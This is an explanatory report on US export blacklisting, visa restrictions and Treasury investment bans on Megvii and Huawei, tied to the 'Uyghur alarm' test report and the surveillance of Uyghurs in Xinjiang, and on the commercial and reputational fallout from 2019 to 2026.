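# US sanctions and commercial consequences for Megvii and Huawei over surveillance in Xinjiang

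## The export blacklist of October 2019

Megvii and Huawei are Chinese technology companies that have faced US export controls, investment bans and the loss of business partners since 2019. The US government has justified several of these measures by citing the companies' alleged role in the surveillance of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people of Xinjiang in China's far west. The best-known evidence against the two companies jointly is a Huawei report on a test of Megvii software with a "Uyghur alarm", which became public only in December 2020. By then Megvii had been on the US export blacklist for 14 months. Huawei had been on it for almost 19 months, on other grounds.

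Megvii, based in Beijing, develops facial recognition software and licenses it to other companies. Its product Face++ unlocks smartphones, approves mobile payments and checks identities at Chinese banks, railway stations and airports, as Dai reported in the South China Morning Post article *AI unicorn Megvii not behind app used for surveillance in Xinjiang*. Huawei, a far larger company based in Shenzhen, makes telecommunications networks and phones, and designs chips through its subsidiary HiSilicon.

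Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (May 2019) reports that since late 2016 the Chinese government has subjected the 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims of Xinjiang to mass detention, political indoctrination and limits on movement. It cites estimates that up to one million people are held in "political education" camps. Much of the policing relies on a database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). Officials use a phone app to enter personal details, including a person's height and the colour of their car, and the system links these to the person's identity card number. It also tracks phones, identity cards and vehicles, and flags people who use a phone registered to someone else, use more electricity than normal, or leave their home area without police permission. Officers then investigate, and some of those flagged are sent to the camps.

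Chinese authorities defend this as counter-terrorism. They point to violence such as the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi, the regional capital, and said in a March 2019 white paper that they had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. Human Rights Watch replied that many, if not most, of the behaviours the IJOP flags have no clear link to terrorism. The app also treats 51 network tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious.

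### The evidence against Megvii before the listing

In April 2019 the New York Times reported that Chinese police were using artificial intelligence to pick out Uyghurs far beyond Xinjiang, in wealthy cities such as Hangzhou and Wenzhou. According to Hong Kong Free Press's (2019) account of the findings, one city in central China had checked whether residents were Uyghurs 500,000 times in a month. The software sorted faces by whether they looked Uyghur, whereas ordinary facial recognition matches a face to a named person. Police could then search the records of everyone the software had marked. By contrast, Human Rights Watch found that most of the IJOP app's triggers were neutral as to ethnicity and religion.

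A more specific allegation against Megvii came about two weeks after the Times report, in Human Rights Watch's study of the IJOP app. The group had obtained a November 2017 version of the app in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. The researchers had no username or password and did not connect to the police servers, so they rebuilt what they could of the app's pages from the code. They traced the app to a developer then wholly owned by China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned military contractor. They also found Face++ code in the app, and the group named Megvii as the supplier of its facial recognition. Trade outlets repeated the claim, as in Biometric Update's *Megvii accused of providing facial biometrics for repressive Chinese surveillance system*.

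In early June 2019, about a month after making the claim, Human Rights Watch issued a correction saying that the Face++ code was inoperable and that Megvii "seems not to have collaborated" in building the app, as Dai reported. ABC News had carried the original allegation in *China is using app to collect personal information on its citizens* (Ordonez and Jung, 2019), and an update to the story said that the group now had no evidence of Megvii technology at work in the app. Megvii denied any relationship with the database and said it did not know why its code was there, according to BloombergQuint's *Rights Group Corrects Report Tying Megvii to Xinjiang Police*. Human Rights Watch stood by the thrust of its report and said its recommendations applied to any company providing public security technology in Xinjiang.

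One of the most specific public claims about Megvii and Xinjiang was found to be wrong and corrected four months before the US government blacklisted the company. The correction does not clear Megvii, because it concerned a single app, which officers use mainly to collect data and file reports, and that app's code could reveal little about the software behind street cameras. But the IJOP app is not good evidence for the blacklisting, and accounts that still cite the uncorrected claim repeat the error.

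### The rule

On 7 October 2019 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, signed a rule adding 28 Chinese organisations to the Entity List. The list names foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled US goods, software or technology without a licence. The bureau began it in February 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction programmes. It later widened the grounds to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, with human rights counted as a foreign policy interest.

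Twenty of the 28 entities were police bodies: the Public Security Bureau of the Xinjiang regional government, 18 bureaus beneath it and the Xinjiang Police College. The other eight were companies. Megvii, SenseTime and Yitu develop facial recognition, Hikvision and Dahua make surveillance cameras, iFlytek works on speech recognition, Meiya Pico works on digital forensics, and Yixin is a technology firm with addresses in Urumqi and Beijing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) describes the police bodies as "engaging in" activities contrary to US foreign policy interests and the companies as "enabling" them. The bureau tied all 28 to China's "campaign of repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.

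The bureau gave no public justification beyond that sentence. It described no contract, product or deployment involving Megvii or any of the other seven companies, so an outsider cannot tell whether officials relied on the Times report, on the public record generally or on intelligence.

The legal test did not require officials to explain more. The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. The Commerce Department chairs the committee, which also includes officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that an organisation has been or is involved in activities contrary to US interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. This is a much lower standard than proof in court. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs*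 (2016, last updated November 2025) explains that the conduct need not involve any American product. The bureau also did not have to publish a proposal and invite comments first, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such rules from the usual procedure.

The committee adds a name to the list by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove or change one, so a single department can keep a company on the list.

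For all 28 organisations, the bureau required a licence for every item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These items include all goods, software and technology under US export jurisdiction, even some made outside the United States, so an American-made office printer needs a licence just as a powerful chip does. The bureau reviews nearly all applications under a presumption of denial, meaning that it refuses them unless the applicant gives a strong reason to approve. It reviews a few categories case by case, mostly equipment for detecting or protecting against explosives, radiation and chemical or biological agents, along with medical products and retail consumer goods that protect against such agents. These items are of little use to a company that trains face recognition models. The exceptions that usually let exporters ship some controlled goods without a licence are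 not available for the 28 organisations.

### What a US firm could still do with Megvii

Suppose a US firm wants to sell Megvii a processor, use Megvii's software in its own products, and buy Megvii's shares.

The listing covers the processor, so the firm must apply for a licence and should expect a refusal. Selling through a middleman does not avoid the requirement, which applies whether Megvii is the purchaser, an intermediate recipient, the final recipient or the end user. The rule also covers transfers inside China, so a distributor in Shenzhen that already holds the chip would need a licence to pass it to Megvii. The only exception was for shipments already aboard a carrier on 9 October 2019 under an actual order, which could go ahead.

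Buying Megvii's software is lawful, as the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in separate guidance that a listing does not prohibit purchases from the listed company. The Bureau advised buyers to check whether the product contains US-origin items and, if so, whether Megvii received them with the proper authorisation. An American customer that sends Megvii controlled code or technical data so that Megvii can adapt the product is exporting, and needs a licence.

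The Entity List governs only exports, re-exports and transfers, so it does not restrict the purchase of a company's shares. According to the bureau's guide, the regulations do not in themselves prohibit even a bank transfer involving a company on the list, provided that the transfer has no connection to an unlawful transaction. Megvii had an initial public offering (IPO) pending in Hong Kong in October 2019, so whether investors could buy its shares could soon have become a practical question. The Treasury later banned purchases of the shares under different powers.

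The measure's legal scope was narrower than the word "blacklist" suggests, but its practical effect probably went further. The bureau tells US companies that transactions "of any nature" with a listed organisation carry a red flag, its term for a warning sign that calls for extra checks. A cautious legal department may well decide that a lawful purchase is not worth the trouble, and deals abandoned this way don't appear in counts of licence applications.

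Universities faced a similar problem. Releasing controlled technology or source code to an employee of a listed company can require a licence even within the United States, because the regulations treat the release as a "deemed export". Joint research with a listed company therefore became a matter for export lawyers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reviewed its work with SenseTime after the listing.

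Beijing protested immediately. Hours later, Washington announced visa restrictions on Chinese officials over Xinjiang. China protested again in similar terms, denying any abuses and accusing the United States of using "made-up pretexts" to interfere (Hong Kong Free Press, 2019). The Chinese embassy in Washington said China's measures were lawful, targeted the roots of extremism and had the support of all 25 million people in Xinjiang. The claim of unanimous support is hard to take seriously, given what Human Rights Watch had documented about how critics there were treated.

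### Why Huawei was already on the list

The Commerce Department had listed Huawei five months before Megvii, effective 16 May 2019, and its stated reasons did not include Xinjiang. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) bases the listing on alleged violations of Iran sanctions. Federal prosecutors in New York had indicted Huawei on 13 counts, including knowingly causing goods, technology and banking services to flow from the United States to Iran without a Treasury licence, and conspiring to obstruct the Treasury office that enforces sanctions. The committee applied the same "reasonable cause" test that it later applied to Megvii, but for Huawei it could cite a detailed public indictment.

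Huawei's terms were slightly harsher than Megvii's, with a presumption of denial for every item subject to the EAR and no categories set aside for case-by-case review. The bureau also named 68 non-US affiliates of Huawei, including HiSilicon, across 26 countries and territories, because it expected Huawei to use them to get around the restrictions. Megvii's entry consisted of one company name and two addresses in Beijing.

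Human rights became part of the official US case against Huawei in July 2020. On 15 July, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced visa restrictions on employees of Chinese technology companies that help governments commit abuses, including in Xinjiang, according to the Inquirer's *US to hit Huawei employees with visa bans for rights abuses* (2020). The Washington Times (2020) quoted Pompeo's statement, which named Huawei as an arm of the Communist Party's "surveillance state" that enables mass internment camps in Xinjiang. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that the restrictions relied on a section of US immigration law that lets the secretary of state bar a foreigner whose entry could have serious adverse consequences for foreign policy.

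These restrictions barred "certain" employees from entering the country but did not limit what Huawei could buy or sell. In imposing them, the US government publicly linked Huawei to the camps five months before the test report with Megvii became public. Washington's Xinjiang complaint against Huawei therefore predates that report, but it should not be treated as a reason for the 2019 export listing.

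### The listings in late 2026

The October 2019 rule set no end date for the listings. A listed company can ask for removal in writing, with reasons, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations. The committee has 30 days to review the request after receiving it, though the bureau's checks beforehand can add to that time. The restrictions stay in force until the committee has agreed unanimously to the removal and the bureau has published it.

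The treatment of subsidiaries has been changing. Under the bureau's long-standing approach, a listing applies to a company's branches and divisions but not to a separately incorporated subsidiary, unless the subsidiary acts as a front for its parent. A US firm could therefore sell to an unlisted Megvii subsidiary without an Entity List licence, as long as the goods were not really meant for Megvii and no other export control applied.

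In September 2025 the bureau closed that gap with the Affiliates Rule. Any company owned 50 percent or more by listed organisations, directly or indirectly, would automatically face the same restrictions as its owners. The rule combines the stakes of all listed owners, so it would cover a joint venture in which Megvii and SenseTime each held a quarter. The change mattered less for Huawei, which already had dozens of affiliates listed by name, than for a company whose entry covered only itself.

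The rule was in force for about six weeks. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the United States suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after President Trump met President Xi in Busan, South Korea, and in exchange China suspended the rare-earth export controls it had announced that October. In its notice in the Federal Register (2025), the bureau estimated that the pause would spare exporters 245 licence applications over the year for affiliates of all listed organisations. The estimate is small, but it excludes sales that firms would have abandoned without applying.

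The rule was due to return automatically on 10 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), published on 9 November, postponed its return to 10 January 2027. On the same day, China's commerce ministry also extended the suspension of its own export controls on 16 US organisations by two months and attributed the step to the latest round of trade talks between the two countries, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The bureau gave no reason for its extension, but the matching terms suggest another exchange of concessions. Whether Megvii's unlisted subsidiaries can keep buying American goods without an Entity List licence after 10 January appears to depend on trade negotiations that have little to do with Xinjiang.

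## The December 2020 test report and the partners who left Huawei

US officials blacklisted Megvii in October 2019 without describing any product. On 8 December 2020, IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) and a parallel article in the Washington Post disclosed that Huawei had used its own equipment to test Megvii face recognition software with a "Uyghur alarm". Two days later a star footballer quit as a Huawei brand ambassador, and the following week the company's communications chief in Denmark resigned. Both men gave the affair as their reason.

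IPVM is a US research and trade publication on video surveillance. For most of its history its readers worked in the industry, according to The Atlantic's *The Tech Site That Took On China's Surveillance State* (2023), but in recent years it had broken a series of stories about Chinese surveillance companies, many of them jointly with large newspapers.

### The document

"Huawei Video Cloud Solution and Megvii Dynamic Face Recognition Interoperability Test Report", dated 8 January 2018, records an interoperability test, which checks whether one company's software runs properly on another's equipment. Huawei had marked the report confidential but hosted it on its public European website, where IPVM found it with a Google search. Huawei deleted it shortly after IPVM asked for comment.

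Huawei supplied the cameras, servers, storage, network equipment and FusionSphere cloud platform, and Megvii the face recognition software. The Standard's *Huawei and Megvii tested software to alert police to Uighurs report says* includes comments that John Honovich, IPVM's president, made to CNBC. He said Megvii's software would generate an alarm and pass it to Huawei's system, where the people monitoring the cameras, such as police, could review it and respond.

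Huawei verified dozens of the software's "basic functions", as the document calls them, for Megvii's product. One of them, "Uyghur alert" (IPVM also translates it as "Uyghur alarm"), is marked "passed". Determining a person's ethnicity from their face is also marked "passed", in a separate box. The software could also estimate gender and age, according to VICE's *Senior Huawei Executive Resigns Over Muslim-Tracking Technology*.

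This is much stronger evidence against Megvii than the claim Human Rights Watch had to correct in 2019. It shows that the two companies jointly tested a function named after one ethnic group and recorded that it worked on their combined system. But the document names no customer and no place where anyone used the software. Nor does "passed" reveal much about accuracy. Honovich himself doubted that software could reliably recognise ethnicity even in perfect conditions, let alone from a badly lit street camera at a distance. (An unreliable alarm could still send police after people, some of them not Uyghurs at all.)

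IPVM had earlier listed 12 Chinese government projects that required software to detect Uyghurs. One was for the police department of Gansu, a province bordering Xinjiang, and dated from January 2018, the same month as the test. This demand suggests a commercial reason for the test, but it doesn't show that Huawei or Megvii won any of the work. Huawei's online marketplace also offered a Megvii face recognition product that had completed joint testing, but the listing gave too little detail for IPVM to tell whether it was the product from the January 2018 test.

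The system ran on Tesla P4 processors made by Nvidia, the US chip company, and the test report praises them for speeding up the software. Nvidia had promoted the same chip as part of Huawei's video product in a September 2017 blog post, which it later deleted. It is unclear whether Nvidia knew about the Uyghur function, and the company did not reply to CNBC's questions. The Entity List did not restrict these chips in January 2018, because neither Huawei nor Megvii was on it yet. On the day the test report became public, Senator Marco Rubio and Representative Jim McGovern wrote to the heads of Nvidia and Intel about surveillance in Xinjiang, but they were responding to a New York Times story from the previous month about other computers.

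### What the companies and Beijing said

The Standard noted that neither company denied the document was genuine. Huawei told IPVM that it was "simply a test" which had "not seen real-world application", and that Huawei supplied only general-purpose products. Nothing in the document contradicts the claim about use, but Huawei offered no evidence for it and declined to answer CNBC's further questions. Huawei's certainty is also odd because Alykhan Velshi, a vice president of Huawei Canada, told Canadian radio in 2020 that the company does not know how customers choose to operate its technology, a remark quoted in The Washington Post's *Documents link Huawei to China surveillance programs* (2021).

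By 10 December Huawei had changed its explanation. It called the document's language "completely unacceptable" and said that the functions described were Megvii's and that a subcontractor had approved the document, according to Reuters' *Griezmann ends commercial relationship with Huawei, cites China's treatment of Muslims* (2020). The Washington Post had reported that Huawei representatives signed the document. Huawei was right that the recognition software belonged to Megvii, which narrows Huawei's role. Who approved the document matters less, because the test had run on Huawei's equipment and Huawei listed Megvii as a certified partner.

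Megvii said its products "are not designed or customized to target or label ethnic groups", and would not discuss the document on the record. Its statement is hard to reconcile with the document, which lists the Uyghur alarm and the ethnicity function as features of Megvii's software. In December, Megvii did not offer the possible defense that it had tested these features but never sold them.

In a fax to CNBC, China's Foreign Ministry called the report "purely slander". It argued that China's use of facial recognition in public places was lawful, prevented crime, went no further than practice in America and Europe, and did not target any ethnic group. Neither company had disowned the document, so the accusation of slander has little support. The claim about targeting is also hard to reconcile with a provincial police department's request for Uyghur detection in its procurement.

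### Griezmann and Zwicky

Antoine Griezmann, a forward for Barcelona and a World Cup winner with France, ended his sponsorship with Huawei on 10 December. He had been an ambassador since 2017 and had appeared in advertisements for its phones. In an Instagram post to more than 30 million followers, he said he was leaving immediately because of "strong suspicions" that Huawei had helped develop a Uyghur alert. He asked the company to do more than deny the accusation, to condemn the "mass repression" as soon as possible and to use its influence to support human rights.

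Huawei said it was saddened. It invited Griezmann to a personal conversation about its work on human rights and discrimination, partly to reassure its other customers and partners, according to The China Project's *Griezmann cuts tie with Huawei over Uyghur treatment*. Its statement did not include the condemnation he had asked for.

The reaction in China was mild. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying said that Griezmann's choice of partners was "his business" (Holroyd, 2020, *Antoine Griezmann*). The state-run Global Times complained that he had never been to Xinjiang. A year earlier, when Arsenal midfielder Mesut Özil criticised the treatment of Uyghurs, Chinese state television dropped one of his club's matches and a video game removed him from its Chinese version. Barcelona, which had more than eight million followers on the Chinese social network Weibo, declined to comment on Griezmann's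 decision.

Tommy Zwicky, vice president of communications at Huawei Denmark, was the next to leave. On 15 December a Danish journalist asked him on Twitter how he would explain the reports. "I can't, therefore I have resigned," Zwicky replied, in a tweet he later deleted. The next day he confirmed to VICE that he had left because of how Huawei handled the case. Zwicky, a former journalist, had been in the job for six months and would not say more until his contract ended in February.

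Huawei played down Zwicky's rank. BBC News' *Huawei* reported that his boss called him a low-level PR manager and that the company objected to the title of vice president. But articles from the time of his appointment used that title and quoted the head of Huawei Denmark welcoming a "well-known and respected name". BBC News also heard that around 2019 Western employees had asked head office about its work for the authorities in Xinjiang and felt they never got a satisfactory answer. Zwicky was therefore probably not the only employee with doubts, though he is the only one known to have resigned over the test report. Huawei's communications director in Britain, Edward Brewster, announced his departure on the same day as Zwicky's tweet, but nothing public connects it to the affair. Brewster was moving to New Zealand with his family and did not mention the Uyghurs.

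By 17 December IPVM had collected reactions to the report from four members of the US Congress and one member each of the Canadian, British and European parliaments. The harshest came from Senator Ben Sasse, who called Huawei "genocidal maniacs" and wanted Washington to warn other countries that doing business with the company would have consequences. The politicians made these comments to reporters or on Twitter and did not announce any new measures. The State Department later cited the media reports in its annual human rights report, and the Treasury repeated the allegation when it banned investment in Megvii in 2021.

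### Other products, and the patents

On 12 December the Washington Post published a second investigation, in which Dou and Harwell (2020) reported that Huawei had worked with dozens of security contractors on surveillance products. Huawei's marketing material promoted some of these products as able to identify a person's ethnicity or help suppress protests. The report made it harder to treat the Megvii test as one badly worded document. According to BBC News, four companies besides Megvii had worked with Huawei on products advertised as tracking ethnicity.

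The material also covered a system from iFlytek, which the Commerce Department had blacklisted alongside Megvii. The system could compare recordings from phones or apps with a database of tens of millions of voices, according to Biometric Update's *Huawei allegedly partnered on more biometric ethnicity tracking systems*. After the Post asked for comment, Huawei's product site briefly went offline. It came back with 38 joint products, down from more than 2,000, according to a summary by the Indian news agency ANI.

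Huawei now said that it took the allegations "very seriously" and was investigating. It promised to improve its internal management and repeated that it did not develop or sell systems that identify people by ethnic group.

In January 2021 IPVM revealed a group of Chinese patent filings, including one that Huawei had filed with the Chinese Academy of Sciences in July 2018, six months after the Megvii test. BBC News' *Huawei patent mentions use of Uighur-spotting tech* reported that the filing describes a way to recognise pedestrians' features whatever their posture, and that it lists "race" among those features, with Han and Uyghur as examples. Huawei said that identifying race had never been part of the research and that it would ask the Chinese patent office for permission to delete the reference. A month earlier it had blamed a subcontractor for the language of the test report, but it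 had filed this application itself.

Megvii's June 2019 filing covers a method for correcting wrongly labelled faces in a database, and its sample labels include "Uighur" and "non-Uighur". Megvii said the wording was "open to misunderstanding" and that it would withdraw the application. It also went further than it had in December, saying it had never developed software that labels people by ethnicity and would not do so. In the same statement, it admitted that it had "lacked appropriate control" of its marketing, sales and operations materials, which might explain a careless brochure but not a test in which the function passed.

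A patent application shows what engineers thought worth describing and protecting, but many never lead to products. Other Chinese companies filed similar applications. One from SenseTime, which was also blacklisted in 2019, mentions searching for a bearded Uyghur in sunglasses, and the company called the references "regrettable". Filings by Alibaba and Baidu mention classifying people by ethnicity without naming Uyghurs, and both companies said they would not allow such use. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told BBC News that the Ministry of Public Security requires its video surveillance networks to detect ethnicity, Uyghurs in particular, so a company selling to the police has to offer the function. Charles Rollet, an IPVM researcher, made much the same argument to Asher-Schapiro in *Chinese tech patents tools that can detect, track Uighurs*. If they are right, the Megvii test was ordinary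 sales preparation, which makes Huawei's account of an isolated lapse less believable.

Huawei does not appear to have published any result of its investigation. IPVM asked for updates and was still adding to its article in October 2021, but recorded none. In December 2021 The Washington Post reported on more than 100 Huawei presentations, including several about surveillance projects in Xinjiang. According to one, a face recognition system that Huawei built with the start-up DeepGlint had been used in Urumqi since 2017 and had helped police there catch suspects. The slides do not mention Uyghurs, and the newspaper could not establish who had seen them. Huawei replied that it had "no knowledge" of the projects, although its logo was on every slide. None of this shows that police ever used the Megvii alarm, but it does damage Huawei's broader claim to have been a distant supplier of general-purpose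 equipment.

### The commercial cost

Neither side disclosed what Griezmann's contract was worth, and there seems to be no press estimate. The $135 million often cited beside his name is what Barcelona paid to sign him, not the value of the sponsorship. There is also no public figure for any phone sales or contracts Huawei lost because of the test report. Even a measured fall in sales would be hard to attribute to the report, because Huawei was already under US export controls when the story broke, and several Western governments have shut it out of their 5G networks for fear of spying.

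The damage was therefore mostly to Huawei's reputation in Europe, where it sold many phones under its own name and where Griezmann was famous. Megvii's reputation was less exposed because it licenses its software to other companies, and no partner is known to have left it over the report. Megvii's share prospectus had named Emmanuel Lagarrigue of the French company Schneider Electric as a member of its AI ethics committee, but he told IPVM that he had declined the invitation in 2019 and never joined.

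Other footballers did not follow Griezmann at once. His teammate Lionel Messi had become a Huawei ambassador earlier in 2020. Robert Lewandowski, the Bayern Munich striker and Poland captain, had been one since 2015, and Holroyd asked at the time whether he might be next. Lewandowski left in March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine. His agent gave no reason. AFP's *Lewandowski drops sponsor Huawei amid Ukraine crisis* (2022) reports that Polish media linked the decision to a Daily Mail article accusing Huawei of helping Russia defend its networks against hackers, which Huawei's Polish branch called "fake news". Because he left 15 months after Griezmann, his exit should not be counted as a consequence of the Uyghur alarm.

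## The Treasury ban on investment, 2021 to 2026

The export blacklist restricted what Americans could send to Megvii and Huawei but did not stop them from investing in either company. The Treasury later banned some of this investment. The ban covered Huawei first, as an alleged military company, and Megvii from December 2021, when the Treasury cited the surveillance of Uyghurs.

### From military companies to surveillance companies

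President Trump signed Executive Order 13959 on 12 November 2020. It barred US persons (US citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone in the United States) from buying the publicly traded shares or debt of what the government called "Communist Chinese military companies". The restrictions took effect on 11 January 2021, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Current Status of Restrictions on Securities of Chinese Military Companies* (2021). The order's annex listed Huawei only as "Huawei". Sullivan & Cromwell's *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Sanctions Targeting Communist Chinese Military Companies* (2020) explains that investors could not tell whether this meant the manufacturer or its parent company until the Treasury published a fuller list. The order came almost four weeks before the test report with the Uyghur alarm became public, so the publicity cannot have prompted it.

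President Biden rewrote the order on 3 June 2021. His Executive Order 14032, published in the Federal Register as *Addressing the Threat From Securities Investments That Finance Certain Companies* (2021), declared that the use of Chinese surveillance technology outside China, and its development or use to assist repression, threatened the United States. The treasury secretary, after consulting the secretary of state, could name any company that operates or "has operated" in China's defence or surveillance technology sectors. The treasury secretary could also name any company that owned or controlled such a company, or was owned or controlled by one.

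The order does not define the surveillance technology sector or require evidence that a company took part in any abuse. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers US financial sanctions, says in its guidance *Chinese Military Companies Sanctions* that it expects to target surveillance abroad by Chinese technology companies, and technology that "is, was, or can be used" to watch religious or ethnic minorities. The words "can be used" would cover almost any face recognition system.

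The annex to Biden's order named 59 companies, but not Megvii. The 59 became the first entries on the NS-CMIC List, the Treasury's list of Chinese defence and surveillance companies whose publicly traded securities US persons may not buy or sell. A White House fact sheet grouped them by sector and listed only Hikvision and Huawei under surveillance technology. It also listed both under defence, so neither company's place on the list depended on the new surveillance category. The fact sheet gave no reasons for individual companies.

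### The designations of December 2021

OFAC added SenseTime Group Limited to the investment ban on 10 December 2021 and eight more companies on 16 December, its first additions since June, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel (2021). The eight were the face recognition developers Megvii, Yitu and CloudWalk, the drone maker DJI, the supercomputer maker Dawning (also known as Sugon), and the security technology firms Leon Technology, NetPosa and Meiya Pico. All eight were already on the Entity List.

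The US Treasury's *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms* makes its case against Megvii in one paragraph. It accuses Beijing Kuangshi, a Megvii subsidiary, of developing customised software for the surveillance of ethnic minorities, including a program that could recognise people as Uyghur and "send automated alarms to government authorities". The Treasury added that Megvii had exported face recognition software to Thailand and Pakistan, but did not allege any abuse there.

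The Treasury's description of the alarm closely matches the test report, in which Megvii's "Uyghur alert" passed when tested on Huawei equipment. The Treasury named no source, but the report had been public for a year and is the most likely one. It does not support the whole accusation, because it does not show that Megvii customised anything for a client or that any authority received an alarm. The Treasury itself described only what the software "could" do and did not claim that anyone used it.

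The Treasury made more specific claims about several of the other companies. It said DJI had supplied drones to the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau, and a Sugon subsidiary had built a computing centre in Urumqi for monitoring people and predictive policing. It also said SenseNets, a NetPosa subsidiary, had at one point tracked more than 2.5 million people in Xinjiang. The Treasury named Leon Technology as one of the key companies that helped build the IJOP policing database and did not link Megvii to it, which is consistent with the correction Human Rights Watch issued in 2019. The Treasury named no customer in Xinjiang in its paragraph on Megvii.

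Megvii had said in January 2021 that it had never developed software that labels people by ethnicity. The Treasury's case contradicts this, but the dispute hardly mattered legally, because the order only required the Treasury to determine that Megvii, or a company it owned, had operated in the surveillance technology sector. Megvii supplied face recognition for security cameras, so it would have trouble denying that.

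### What the ban forbids

The ban covers a company's publicly traded securities, as well as securities derived from them or designed to provide exposure to them, such as options, depositary receipts and index funds. It applies in any currency and any country, whether the securities trade on an exchange or over the counter.

The investment ban takes effect 60 days after the Treasury adds a company to its list. US investors who already own the company's securities may sell them until 365 days after the addition. For Megvii these dates were 14 February and 16 December 2022, according to the entries reproduced in BankersOnline's *OFAC updates its lists* (2021). Investors who choose to keep the securities can still collect cash dividends, but they need OFAC's authorisation to sell after the deadline.

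The order does not freeze a company's assets or restrict trade with it in goods and services. It also does not cover stakes in companies whose securities are not publicly traded, so Feng and Fromer, in *US sanctions DJI and AI firms including Megvii*, were too broad in describing the list as barring US investors from taking financial stakes in the named firms.

The investment ban does not automatically extend to subsidiaries. Under many other sanctions programmes, OFAC treats a company as sanctioned if sanctioned owners hold at least half of it, but this ban covers only companies whose names exactly match an entry on the list. The Treasury made its accusation against Beijing Kuangshi but listed the parent company, Megvii Technology Limited, which is registered in the Cayman Islands.

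In December 2021, a US pension fund might have owned both units in an index fund of Chinese shares, including Sugon's, and a privately bought stake in Megvii.

From 14 February 2022 the pension fund could not buy more units of the index fund, even if Sugon made up only a tiny share of it, because OFAC sets no minimum share. Even reinvesting dividends in new units would have counted as a purchase. The pension fund could sell its units until 16 December 2022, and after that it could only hold them. If the index fund sold its Sugon shares and held no other banned securities, normal trading could resume. A fund manager with American clients therefore had good reason to drop Sugon, even for clients the ban did not cover.

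The order did not affect the pension fund's stake in Megvii. Megvii's shares were not publicly traded, so the fund could keep them, sell them privately or buy more. If Megvii had completed the Shanghai listing it was then seeking, the stake would probably have become a publicly traded security, and the fund would have needed OFAC's permission to sell it after 16 December 2022.

### Megvii, Huawei and the SenseTime test

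Of the eight companies added on 16 December, Sugon, Leon Technology, NetPosa and Meiya Pico had shares trading in mainland China. The other four, including Megvii, had none, so for Megvii the ban mostly threatened a future sale of shares.

Huawei had no shares on any exchange either, since its employees own the company. But it had borrowed from international investors by issuing dollar bonds through two subsidiaries, Proven Glory Capital and Proven Honour Capital, and the annex to Biden's order lists both. The order's definition of a security includes traded debt, so US persons could not buy these bonds from 2 August 2021 and had until 3 June 2022 to sell any they held. The ban therefore affected Huawei immediately, but only to a limited extent, because the company had been selling yuan bonds in China since 2019.

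SenseTime was a better test of how the ban could affect a surveillance company's finances, because it was in the middle of a Hong Kong IPO when the Treasury named it. SenseTime postponed the offering as a result, Feng and Fromer reported. It called the accusations unfounded and relaunched the offering within days. Its shares began trading on 30 December 2021, and it raised about $740 million, close to its original target.

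Cornerstone investors, who commit to buying shares before an offering opens, bought about two thirds of the offering, and Chinese state-backed funds were prominent among them. SenseTime excluded US investors, citing changing US regulation.

The law may not have required SenseTime to exclude US investors. The Treasury had named SenseTime Group Limited, but its parent, SenseTime Group Inc., was selling the shares, and OFAC's guidance limits the ban to companies whose names exactly match those listed. SenseTime evidently did not want to rely on that distinction, since the Treasury could have added the parent at any time.

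The ban delayed SenseTime's IPO by about two weeks and kept American buyers out, but the company still raised the money. Nobody can say what price the shares would have fetched if American investors had been bidding. SenseTime's success also doesn't show that Megvii could have done the same, because state-backed funds may have been more willing to rescue a sale that was already under way.

### Too narrow or too broad?

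One criticism of the ban is that it was too narrow. A US venture capital firm could still put new money directly into Megvii, while an American saver's index fund could not buy Sugon shares from another investor, even though that trade would bring Sugon no cash. US persons may also manage a foreign fund that buys the banned securities, as long as the purchase is not made for an American's benefit or to deliberately evade the ban.

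The White House described the prohibitions as "intentionally targeted and scoped". That is a reasonable justification for leaving out trade in goods, because a wider ban would have affected Americans who wanted to buy DJI drones. It is a less convincing justification for leaving out private investment, which a company like Megvii depends on before it sells shares to the public. The ban on public trading still has some effect on a company's funding, since investors pay less for shares they expect to have trouble selling later.

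Lawyers at Morrison & Foerster made the opposite complaint in *Morrison & Foerster Discusses U.S. Treasury Sanctions on Chinese Military Companies* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021). They called OFAC's treatment of funds under Trump's original order an aggressive "one drop" test, because any holding of the banned securities put a fund off limits. Biden's version kept that rule. Both complaints have some merit, since the order is strict about public securities and does not restrict private ones.

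### Private investment since 2025

A separate Treasury programme, the Outbound Investment Security Program, restricts private investment. Biden ordered it in August 2023, and it took effect on 2 January 2025. The programme covers US investments in Chinese companies that work on artificial intelligence, semiconductors or quantum technology. It bans some of these investments and requires investors to report others to the Treasury.

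For a company developing AI, the outcome can depend on surveillance. According to Pillsbury's *Prohibited and Notifiable Transactions*, US persons may not invest in a company that develops an AI system designed exclusively for government intelligence or mass surveillance, or one that the company intends for such use. If the system is designed for mass surveillance among other purposes, the investor generally only has to notify the Treasury. (Separately, the rule bans investment in developers of very large models, those trained with more than 10^25 computational operations.)

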